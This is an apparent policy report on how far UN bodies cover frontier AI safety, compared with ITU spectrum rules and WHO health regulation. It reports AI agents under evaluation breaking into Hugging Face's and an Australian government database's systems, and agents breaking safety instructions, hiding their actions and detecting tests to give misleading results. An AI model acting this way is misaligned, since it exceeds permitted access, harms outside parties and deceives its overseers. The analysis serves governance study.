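A few UN texts also apply at every stage. UNESCO's Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, starting with research. According to UNRIC, the human rights office has reported on how the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to technology companies, including their work on AI. Under those principles, every company should look for harm it might cause and prevent it, and this applies to training runs as well as finished products. These texts therefore cover frontier developers, but they give no method for testing a model, and the UN does not penalize companies that ignore them.

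### Who has which task

The table lists the main tasks in frontier safety and, for each, any UN body that could do it. It includes treaties that UN bodies serve, because omitting them would understate the UN's coverage.

| Task | UN bodies or treaties with a mandate | What they have issued | Can they require anything of a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | ITU for technical standards, WHO for health uses | Methods for benchmarking health AI; guidance on large multimodal models | No |
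| Security of models | ITU | General security standards; early work on AI agents | No |
| Incident reporting | None with a specific mandate | The Scientific Panel's review of practice in other industries | No |
| Misuse in biology | Biological Weapons Convention, Security Council, WHO | A treaty of 1972, Security Council resolution 1540, laboratory guidance | Only through national law |
| Misuse in cyberattack | UN drugs and crime office, General Assembly | A cybercrime convention adopted in 2024; voluntary norms for states | Only through national law, in states that ratify |
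| Loss of human control | Scientific Panel, Security Council | A thematic brief; a briefing in September 2026 | The Panel cannot; the Council could, through a binding resolution |

The UN's coverage of general-purpose AI is best for misuse. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, requires every state to forbid private groups and individuals from acquiring biological weapons. A government could reasonably conclude that it should therefore stop chatbots from helping people make such weapons. But the resolution never mentions AI, and no UN inspector is authorized to test whether a model would help.

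The cybercrime convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect, requires its parties to make intentional unauthorized access to computers a crime. This covers a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, but it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks in without being told to, because a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access.

For ordinary governments, the lack of a UN body matters most in testing. According to the Scientific Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the institutions that could provide independent assessments are "embryonic". eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, which covers the same report, adds that safety assurances still depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. A health ministry in a small country might follow every WHO recommendation on buying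 AI and still be unable to check the underlying model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

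A government that wanted the UN to demand a report on the incident, investigate it, or order a remedy would have had limited options. The ITU has no authority to question a company. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime supports national police but does not investigate companies. Independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council can write to a company and publish the letter, which the company may ignore. The Scientific Panel can study an incident, but only with evidence others make available. For this incident, it drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research.

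That leaves the Security Council, which under the UN Charter may investigate a situation that could lead to friction between countries and can order states to act if it finds a threat to the peace. The order would go to the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The United States could veto it, so in practice no UN body could have required anything against American wishes.

No international standards set out in advance who must investigate an incident involving an AI agent and who must be told about it, as ICAO's standards do for airliner crashes. When an airliner crashes, they require the country where it happened to open an investigation and notify the countries where the aircraft was registered and built, so ICAO does not need to send its own investigators.

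However, the incident is a weaker argument for the UN than it first appears. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a US company, so one American firm's agents attacked another American firm, and American authorities could deal with it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court might order a remedy that no UN agency could.

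Two months later, on 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This is a better example for the UN because the victim was a state and the developer was abroad. Australia is an American ally with capable security agencies and can presumably get answers from the US government or the company. A poorer country might not even have detected the intrusion.

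There have been other cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' part in an earlier incident in May, and that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached outsiders' systems during tests. In each case, the public relied on the developer to confirm what had happened.

### What the Scientific Panel found

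The Panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, about two months after the break-in, which is fast for the UN or for any scientific body. The Panel's members are also more independent than the label "UN panel" might suggest, since the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

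The Panel offers two readings of the incident. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities, in which case better-secured test environments would fix much of the problem. The second, which the Panel considers graver, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better-secured test environments might not fix this, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

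The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It concludes only that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones, which seems right. The House of Lords Library is similarly careful. It quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that some capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, and notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk.

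Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the second reading. They argue that the system did what its developer built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few limits. They think the Panel's language shifts blame from the company to the model, and that ordinary liability law is enough to justify action without a contested theory of catastrophe. Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism does not come from someone hostile to UN work on AI.

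They are right that a company remains responsible for what it builds, and that written traces of an agent's reasoning are weak evidence about its motives. But their account is more compatible with the Panel's than they suggest. If ordinary training reliably produces agents that take harmful shortcuts, that is roughly what the Panel means by misalignment. The Panel also attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and access. The disagreement is mostly about remedies. The Panel warns that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to pay.

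The outcome of this dispute hardly affects the coverage test, because national courts decide liability, and developers and national regulators decide how to train and contain agents. The Panel has no control over these decisions and may not make recommendations about them. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for others to consider.

The Panel found that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a reason to collect incident reports internationally, which the UN might do, even if all enforcement stays national.

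### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could, in principle, order action on frontier AI, so its interest in the subject matters more than another conference. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024. South Korea followed in September 2025. The meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

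Four people briefed it: Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They agreed to a surprising extent on incidents, as Xinhua reports:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, secure channels for sharing threats, and common standards for measuring capabilities.
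- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed global standards for testing, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

Existing law already forbids biological weapons, whatever tools people use to make them, so Amodei's ban would add less than it seems to. It would newly require developers to prevent their models from helping to make such weapons, and give other countries some way to check. Amodei asked for this verification, which would be the difficult part to negotiate.

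Bengio went further than the Panel could when he called for licensing frontier AI and told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". The Panel's brief contains no recommendations or forecast. Governments should probably read his speech as the view of an eminent scientist, not of the Panel.

The states disagreed much more than the briefers did. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN, and Britain stressed company transparency and preparation for accidents, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center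 on International Cooperation.

The Security Council cannot pass a binding resolution on frontier developers for now because the United States is opposed. The Council must also find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39 of the Charter before it can order anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes the Council's thinking on how AI fits that article as underdeveloped. It adds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise and struggles to attribute responsibility when private companies and opaque systems are involved.

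The legal obstacle is smaller than the political one. The Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security in 2014, although there was no aggressor, and resolution 1540 shows that it can impose general duties on all states when its permanent members agree. The Center's paper concludes that the Council has most of the tools it needs but lacks the will to adapt them. The paper recommends recurring briefings and better use of existing expert groups, partly because a new body would need a consensus that does not exist.

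Governments are paying attention to AI. It came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But this attention does not amount to new rules, and *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, who did not expect the latest events to change anything materially at the UN in the short run.

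### Who covers the frontier now

Most of the rules that do reach frontier developers come from elsewhere.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Binding for models on the EU market | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
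| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state | Binding on large frontier developers | In effect since January 2026 |
| G7 reporting framework | Explain how they apply the G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | Running since 2025, managed by the OECD |
| National safety institutes | Give access to models for testing | Mostly voluntary | Working in several countries, including the UK |
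| US pre-release access | Let the government examine models before release | Voluntary | Further agreements under negotiation in mid-2026 |

The EU's rules are the most demanding. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. The developer must evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but those are a separate part of the AI Act. The main limitation is that the duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, so they do less to constrain a model that the company uses only internally.

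SB 53 goes further on that point, requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No UN text provides such a definition, though lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face incident meets California's.

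Even so, California's law is an unreliable safeguard for the rest of the world. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, very little for a frontier developer. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The reports go to a state office that has no duty to warn foreign governments, although it is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

The voluntary arrangements are broader but less binding. The G7 framework makes companies' accounts of their own practices easier to compare but does not verify them. The UK's institute has technical skill, but it relies on developers' permission to test their models. According to eWeek, American officials were negotiating early access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft at about the time of the Global Dialogue. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, so voluntary schemes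 may be firmer than they look on paper, but they still depend on what one administration wants.

Scientific assessment was also under way outside the UN before the Panel existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. Bengio led that report and also co-chairs the UN Panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The Panel mainly adds a mandate from the whole General Assembly and members from every region.

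The United States and China have also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. This could be more useful than any of the UN's meetings, because companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. But the other 191 UN members would learn of an incident only if the United States or China chose to tell them.

These arrangements provide some coverage of testing, security and incident reporting in Europe and California, and much less elsewhere. Other governments benefit when developers apply the same precautions everywhere, which companies often do for convenience, but those governments have no right to the information and no say in the rules.

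### How far the agencies have adapted

Defenders of the agencies reply that the agencies are moving towards covering the models themselves. Their best example is the WHO's guidance on large multimodal models. Some of its advice is for developers and addresses decisions made before a model reaches a hospital, which one would not expect from the argument from stages.

However, the WHO's guidance addresses those decisions from the standpoint of health. A developer that followed it closely would choose better medical data, consult patients and doctors, and allow independent audits, but would learn little about protecting a model from theft or preventing an agent under test from attacking another company. A health agency would have neither the staff nor the authority to write rules on those subjects. The guidance shows that a sector agency can start from a use of AI and address how the underlying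 model is developed, but only within its own subject.

The ITU has no such limit, because its standards can apply to any digital system. It worked with the WHO to develop ways of benchmarking health AI, including tests on data that developers had not seen in advance. These tests are a sound way to check whether software can identify a skin disease. They are less useful for frontier models, because the Scientific Panel reports that leading systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. Hiding the test data does not solve this problem, since a model may behave differently simply because it detects a test.

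On 9 July 2026 the ITU also launched a focus group on trust in AI agents' behaviour and identity, according to UNRIC's list. This is close to the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because if agents carried a reliable identity, a company could find out sooner whose agents were attacking it. But the group only prepares material, which other ITU committees may later turn into a voluntary standard. A standard for agents that deal honestly with other systems would also do little about an agent that is trying to avoid notice.

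Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argues that standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements. This is true when a law or contract refers to the standard. For instance, if the EU adopted an ITU test method for its AI Act, the method would affect every developer selling in Europe. For frontier AI, this is probably the most promising way for an agency's work to gain some force, and it would need a regulator outside the UN.

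The UN has studied this gap quickly but has been slow to do anything binding about it. The Panel wrote its brief in two months, but the review at which governments could strengthen the Panel and the Dialogue is not due until September 2027, 14 months after the incident. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held over those 14 months, the tasks would become between four and eleven times as long.

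Governments have moved faster after other accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, IAEA members adopted a convention that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident with effects across borders. They already had an agency with technical staff, and radiation over Europe had shown that the danger crossed borders. AI has no such agency, and the effects of the Hugging Face incident were less visible. But the convention left reactor safety to national regulators, which made it easier to accept, and a notification rule for AI could also leave safety to them. Oweke points out that member states can introduce a General Assembly resolution at any time, so they need not wait for the 2027 review. A resolution would only be a recommendation, but it could at least define what counts as an incident.

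### Whether frontier safety has to be a UN task

One can accept all of this and still think that the agencies govern AI. Central banks and regulators write the main international rules on bank capital in the Basel Committee, which is outside the UN, but nobody concludes from this that the UN has failed at economic governance. By the same reasoning, the ILO governs automated management and the UNECE governs driverless cars, regardless of who governs frontier models.

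Friederike Schüür, a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, holds a version of this view in Stokel-Walker's article. She thinks countries and regional bodies should do what they can at their own levels, and industry should do what it can through effective self-regulation. The UN should then concentrate on work that crosses those boundaries, such as detecting and sharing information about AI incidents. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, is blunter about the limits in the same article, saying that the power to slow or stop AI lies with a few companies and the governments that host them.

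This division of labour is sensible, and judging the UN by it is fairer than asking why the UN does not inspect data centres. An international office that duplicated the UK's testing would waste the time of scarce experts. Incident reporting, by contrast, becomes more valuable as more countries take part, and UN agencies can offer near-universal membership.

The comparison with banking only partly supports the agencies' case, because bank regulators in most countries can examine the banks they license, while most governments cannot examine the AI models that their hospitals, schools and ministries now depend on. The agencies that advise those governments cannot examine the models either. A hidden fault in a widely used model could undermine the WHO's advice and the ILO's protections at the same time, even if neither agency had made a mistake in its own field. The agencies' work can count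 as governance of particular uses without covering frontier AI, but its quality will depend on safety work that they do not control and mostly cannot check.

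## What the UN's record in telecommunications and health shows

UN agencies governed other technologies and dangers long before AI. The ITU can make rules on radio that bind almost every government, and the WHO can do the same for diseases that spread across borders. Their record is uneven, which makes it useful for judging what UN agencies could achieve on AI.

### How countries share the radio spectrum

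A radio transmitter can drown out another on the same or a nearby frequency, even in a different country. AM signals, for example, bounce off the upper atmosphere and can come down far from the transmitter (Gregg, 1982, *Capitalizing on National Self-Interest*). Governments set up an international body for radio in 1906. Today's rules are in the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds all ITU members, who revise it at a conference about every four years.

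The conference first allocates each band of frequencies to one or more kinds of service, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellite navigation. Allocations can differ between three regions, which the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* describes as roughly Europe, Africa and the Middle East; the Americas; and the Pacific and Far East. National regulators then license particular stations within those bands, and the ITU itself issues no licenses (SatNews, 2026).

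A government must notify the ITU of any station that could cause interference abroad or suffer it, according to ITU's *Guidance for Notification for terrestrial services*. When a country plans a communications satellite, its regulator sends the technical details to the ITU, which publishes them so that other governments can look for conflicts with their own systems. Governments that find a conflict negotiate directly with the country planning the satellite. The regulator then submits the final frequencies, and ITU staff check them against the treaty. If the frequencies conform, the ITU enters them in its Master International Frequency Register, and other governments must take the entry into account when they assign frequencies. If a use breaks the allocation rules, the ITU records it only for information, and only if the government says it will operate the station under a clause that gives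 the station no protection from interference.

This system favours whoever registers first. According to Jakhu's *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, a government with a registered satellite has no legal duty to make room for a later one. Gregg reported that developing countries objected to this and wanted a fair share of frequencies reserved for each country in advance. They partly succeeded, because the Regulations now contain plans that reserve frequencies this way for some satellite bands.

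### Why governments mostly follow the radio rules

The ITU cannot punish a government that breaks the Regulations. Its Radio Regulations Board has 12 part-time members who investigate disputes and make recommendations. The ITU's treaties also allow arbitration, but Jakhu found in 2010 that no government had ever used it, and only 64 of the 192 members had accepted compulsory arbitration. He still concluded that states had largely followed the rules, and Gregg had reached much the same view in 1982.

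The usual explanation is self-interest. If a country ignores its neighbours' frequencies, they may ignore its own in return, and its listeners will hear noise. Registration also protects satellites that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Those affected by interference can detect it and often locate its source without help from the country responsible, so the system depends very little on honest reporting.

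Self-interest does not prevent every violation. Illegal television and radio transmissions partly blinded a European Space Agency satellite that cost €315 million, and the agency had to use a slow process to get them shut down. The problem was probably poor policing by national authorities. Deliberate jamming is harder to deal with, because the government responsible wants the interference.

In 2024 the Board used location data to trace some disruption of European satellites to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and called on Russia to stop immediately, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Used Exclave of Kaliningrad to Disrupt EU Satellites* (2024). It condemned deliberate interference "in the strictest terms", interest.co.nz reports. The interference continued, and by the Board's first meeting of 2026, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reporting that signals from Russian territory had begun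 to affect mobile phone services as well as satellite navigation. Latvia had received no response from Russia (ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*).

Russia has since suffered a small diplomatic setback, though perhaps for reasons other than jamming. In November 2026 it stood for a seat on the Board and received 58 votes, while the candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan won with 111 and 70. It also failed to win a seat on the ITU's 48-member Council. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) quotes Ukraine's ambassador linking the result to the invasion of his country, so the vote is weak evidence that ITU members punish jamming itself.

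Rivalry has damaged the radio regime less than one might expect. China will host the next World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027. In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, written for a Washington think tank, Kane and Scherer (2026) warn that China will push for rules that hurt American interests. They recommend that the United States arrive with clear priorities and fight for them, and they do not suggest staying away. American satellite companies need other countries to respect their frequencies, which probably helps explain why the United States has stayed in the ITU while leaving the WHO.

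### The internet and the Dubai conference

The internet developed outside the ITU. In the 1980s the ITU and ISO promoted an official family of networking standards, but universities and companies mostly adopted a simpler set that American researchers had developed with defence funding. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, has maintained those standards since 1986. ICANN, a non-profit organization in California, has coordinated domain names since 1998. Neither can make binding rules for governments, but network operators follow the standards because their customers could not otherwise reach the rest of the internet.

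In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a different treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which mainly concerns how telephone companies connect and charge for international calls and had not changed since 1988. According to The Hindu, many developing countries wanted better access to the internet, and states such as China and Iran already filtered it closely, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep governments from regulating it. The American and European delegations saw even a slight reference to the internet as a reason not to sign.

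The disputed wording was mild. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries* records that the new text said states "should endeavour to take necessary measures" on spam, and that another provision said the treaty did not address content. The most damaging argument was over a resolution on the internet that was not part of the treaty. Late one night the chairman asked for a "sense of the room", counted a show of name plates and declared the resolution adopted, although the ITU's secretary-general had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. A vote the next day on states' right of access to networks ended any hope of a general agreement.

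*WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so and 55 did not. Those refusing included Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia as well as the United States, the EU and Japan, and they could continue to apply the 1988 version. The secretary-general pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. That was a fair point about legitimacy, but the largest internet companies were based in a country that had refused to sign.

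The ITU's radio conference had revised the Radio Regulations earlier that year without a comparable split. The agency and its members were the same, so the subject must explain most of the difference. Every government accepted that somebody had to divide up the spectrum. In Dubai they disagreed about whether the ITU should deal with the internet at all, and those that refused the treaty lost little because their networks still connected to everyone else's.

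ITU members still disagreed about the treaty before their conference in Doha in November 2026. Some proposed reopening negotiations on it and others wanted to stop reviewing it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how they had settled the matter. The Carnegie Endowment paper by Klein and Patrick presents cyberspace governance as a warning about discord between major powers. That seems too gloomy about purely technical coordination, since the internet's names and protocols work well without a treaty. It is fairer about security and government control, where engineers cannot settle the dispute.

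### The WHO's power to bind its members

The WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, where all members vote, to adopt regulations on five listed subjects. These regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. A government that does nothing has therefore accepted the rules, unlike with an ordinary treaty, which a government must actively join.

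The World Health Assembly can adopt binding regulations on quarantine and similar measures, the naming of diseases, diagnostic procedures, the safety of medicines in international trade, and the advertising of those medicines. It has used this power only for disease names and for the International Health Regulations. On a generous reading, it could also adopt binding standards for AI software that diagnoses patients. Nothing suggests that members want this, and the countries with the largest AI developers could opt out.

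The current International Health Regulations date from 2005. Governments that are party to them must:

- maintain the ability to detect and respond to outbreaks;
- run a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour;
- report an event within 24 hours of finding that it may be an international emergency;
- give a first answer within 24 hours when the WHO asks about an outbreak it has heard of elsewhere;
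- avoid restricting travel and trade more than necessary, and send the WHO their reasons for major restrictions within 48 hours.

The Regulations also help officials decide what to report. Officials must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For anything else, they ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if the answer to any two questions is yes. This test can cover a disease nobody has seen before.

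After China concealed the spread of SARS in 2003, the WHO's members agreed that it could also use reports from journalists, doctors and others, without waiting for governments to report outbreaks. But it still cannot send investigators into a country without permission, and it cannot penalize a government that fails to report an outbreak.

### What reviews of COVID-19 found

The WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China about them the next day and got an answer on 3 January, later than the International Health Regulations allow. A Chinese research team made the virus's genome public on 11 January, a day before the government shared it. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January.

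The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did. The panel was at least as critical of national governments. Most of them waited through February to see what would happen, so the WHO's delay mattered less than it would have if they had acted promptly on the declaration.

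A separate committee reviewed the Regulations that year and found most of the rules sound, but concluded that governments had not followed them well enough, particularly the rules on preparedness. It also found no robust way to check compliance or hold governments to account. Many governments restricted travel, often without giving the WHO their reasons. The available measures of preparedness also proved misleading, since some rich countries with high scores had very high death rates.

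The incentives largely explain this. A government that reports an outbreak quickly may lose trade and tourism within days, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. When South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments almost immediately banned travellers from southern Africa. Health ministers elsewhere would have learned that reporting an outbreak can hurt their own country. In radio, by contrast, a government that registers a frequency gains protection that it wants.

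Governments amended the Regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, about 15 months after adoption, without each parliament having to ratify them. The United States rejected them in July 2025. The opt-out procedure can therefore apply new rules to most governments fairly quickly, but it cannot bind a powerful government that objects.

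### Gavi and the Global Fund

Organizations outside the WHO do some of the most successful work in global health. Gavi, which began in 2000 with $750 million from the Gates Foundation, pays for vaccines in poorer countries. The Global Fund followed in 2002 to finance work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Donors wanted measurable results and a role for foundations and patients' groups, which have little formal power in the WHO's assembly of governments.

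The division of labour is clearest for vaccines. The WHO recommends which vaccines to use and checks that a manufacturer's product is safe and well made. Gavi pays for most of the doses, UNICEF buys them, and health ministries organize the injections. The WHO's check is voluntary, but manufacturers agree to it because UNICEF and other large buyers usually require WHO approval.

Gavi says it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children, and the Global Fund says its partnership has saved tens of millions of lives. Neither figure separates the organization's contribution from that of governments and other donors, but deaths from measles, AIDS and malaria have fallen since 2000, and the two organizations' large spending very likely helped.

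The arrangement has worked less well for health systems as a whole. Each organization has its own applications, reporting rules and schedule, so a small ministry can spend a lot of time dealing with donors. Their work also overlaps, because both pay for general needs such as laboratories and supply chains. In the Lusaka Agenda of 2023, more than twenty years after both organizations had started, African governments and donors pressed them to align these efforts.

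Meanwhile the WHO remained short of flexible money. Before the pandemic, members' dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors reserved most of the rest for specific purposes. Governments had been holding down the dues since before Gavi and the Global Fund existed, so it would be unfair to blame those organisations for the shortage. But their success gave donors a good reason to put new money elsewhere, which left less for routine tasks such as watching for outbreaks.

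COVID-19 also showed how far the division of labour depends on rich countries' interests. The WHO, Gavi and the vaccine research fund CEPI ran COVAX, a scheme to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. It delivered fewer than half of them in time, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The failure to share vaccines is the main reason for the WHO's newest treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Members negotiated it as an ordinary treaty, so it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

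The annex is meant to settle a grievance that led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples abroad in 2007. Companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the new system, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and participating manufacturers would share their products. In a pandemic, these manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of what they produced, at least half of it free.

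Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes competing models from African countries and the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be held, the terms on which countries share them, and when a company begins to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or the WHO should negotiate them with each manufacturer, subject to minimum requirements.

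Talks in September brought positions closer but didn't produce consensus, and delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. One of the original negotiators warned against delay that month (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, members repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, more than five years will have passed since governments decided to negotiate, and ratification will take more time.

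### Which conditions hold for AI

The UN's record in the two fields suggests five conditions that make an agency's rules more likely to work. The table compares these conditions with those in frontier AI, where UN agencies' coverage is weakest.

| Condition | Radio spectrum | Disease outbreaks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to comply | Strong, except for deliberate jamming | Weak, because early reporting is costly | Weak for safety, stronger for technical compatibility |
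| Agreed object of regulation | Yes | Mostly | Not yet |
| Information | Victims can often detect and locate interference | Governments often know first, but others can find out | Developers hold most of it |
| Control over private firms | National licences | National regulators, and some contracts with the WHO | Binding duties in a few places |
| Money | Modest needs, though the budget is under strain | Large funds, mostly outside the WHO | Little |

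The incentive to comply is probably the most important of the five, and in frontier safety most incentives work against compliance. Klein and Patrick note that countries and companies have strong reasons to resist regulation because they are competing for the rewards of AI. A developer that skips a month of testing can release its model sooner, and if an agent then breaks into other people's systems, much of the harm falls on others. A severe loss of control would also hurt the developer and its home country, just as radio interference hurts those who cause it. The incentive to prevent it is weaker, though, because interference is immediate and obvious, whereas each developer can believe that its own model will be the safe one.

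Developers have more reason to adopt common standards when their systems need to work together. If one company's agents have to book appointments or make payments through another's, both companies gain from a common way to identify agents and exchange messages. The history of the internet suggests that such standards would spread without a treaty and need not come from the ITU. The ITU's earlier networking standards lost out to the internet's, and it is again drafting standards in competition with industry.

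As an object of regulation, AI looks more like the internet in 2012 than like radio. Everyone measures a radio frequency the same way, but governments have no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous. The EU's threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used in training, and a better method could produce the same abilities with less. Governments may find it easier to agree on criteria for incidents than for models. The four questions in the International Health Regulations are a promising template, because they identify an event by its effects. The equivalent questions for AI might be whether an incident caused serious harm, surprised the developer, reached systems in another country or was likely to happen again.

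Information about AI is harder to get than information about disease. Patients turn up in hospitals, and many laboratories can sequence a virus. When an AI agent misbehaves, the developer usually holds the logs and also controls access to the model, unless it has published the model. A reporting system for AI would therefore need the same right the WHO has to use unofficial sources, such as victims, independent evaluators and the developer's own employees. It would also have to avoid South Africa's experience, because if the first company to report a fault is the only one to lose customers, other companies will report less.

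The leading role of private firms in AI is less of an obstacle than it may appear, because companies are also the main users of radio, and the Radio Regulations apply to them through governments. When SpaceX's Starlink satellites provided service in Iran without Iran's permission, the dispute went to the Radio Regulations Board, and the ITU records submissions from the United States and Norway at the Board's July 2025 meeting. Governments were answerable for the service because satellite operators depend on them for licences and registration. Most countries require no licence to train an AI model, so governments would have to introduce a similar requirement before an international rule could apply to AI companies in this way.

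The WHO has also dealt with companies directly. Since 2011, manufacturers that receive flu samples through its network have signed contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic, and the new annex would extend the idea to other diseases. Companies sign because they need the samples. The UN has nothing that a frontier developer needs as much, though a large group of governments could offer access to their markets in exchange for similar commitments.

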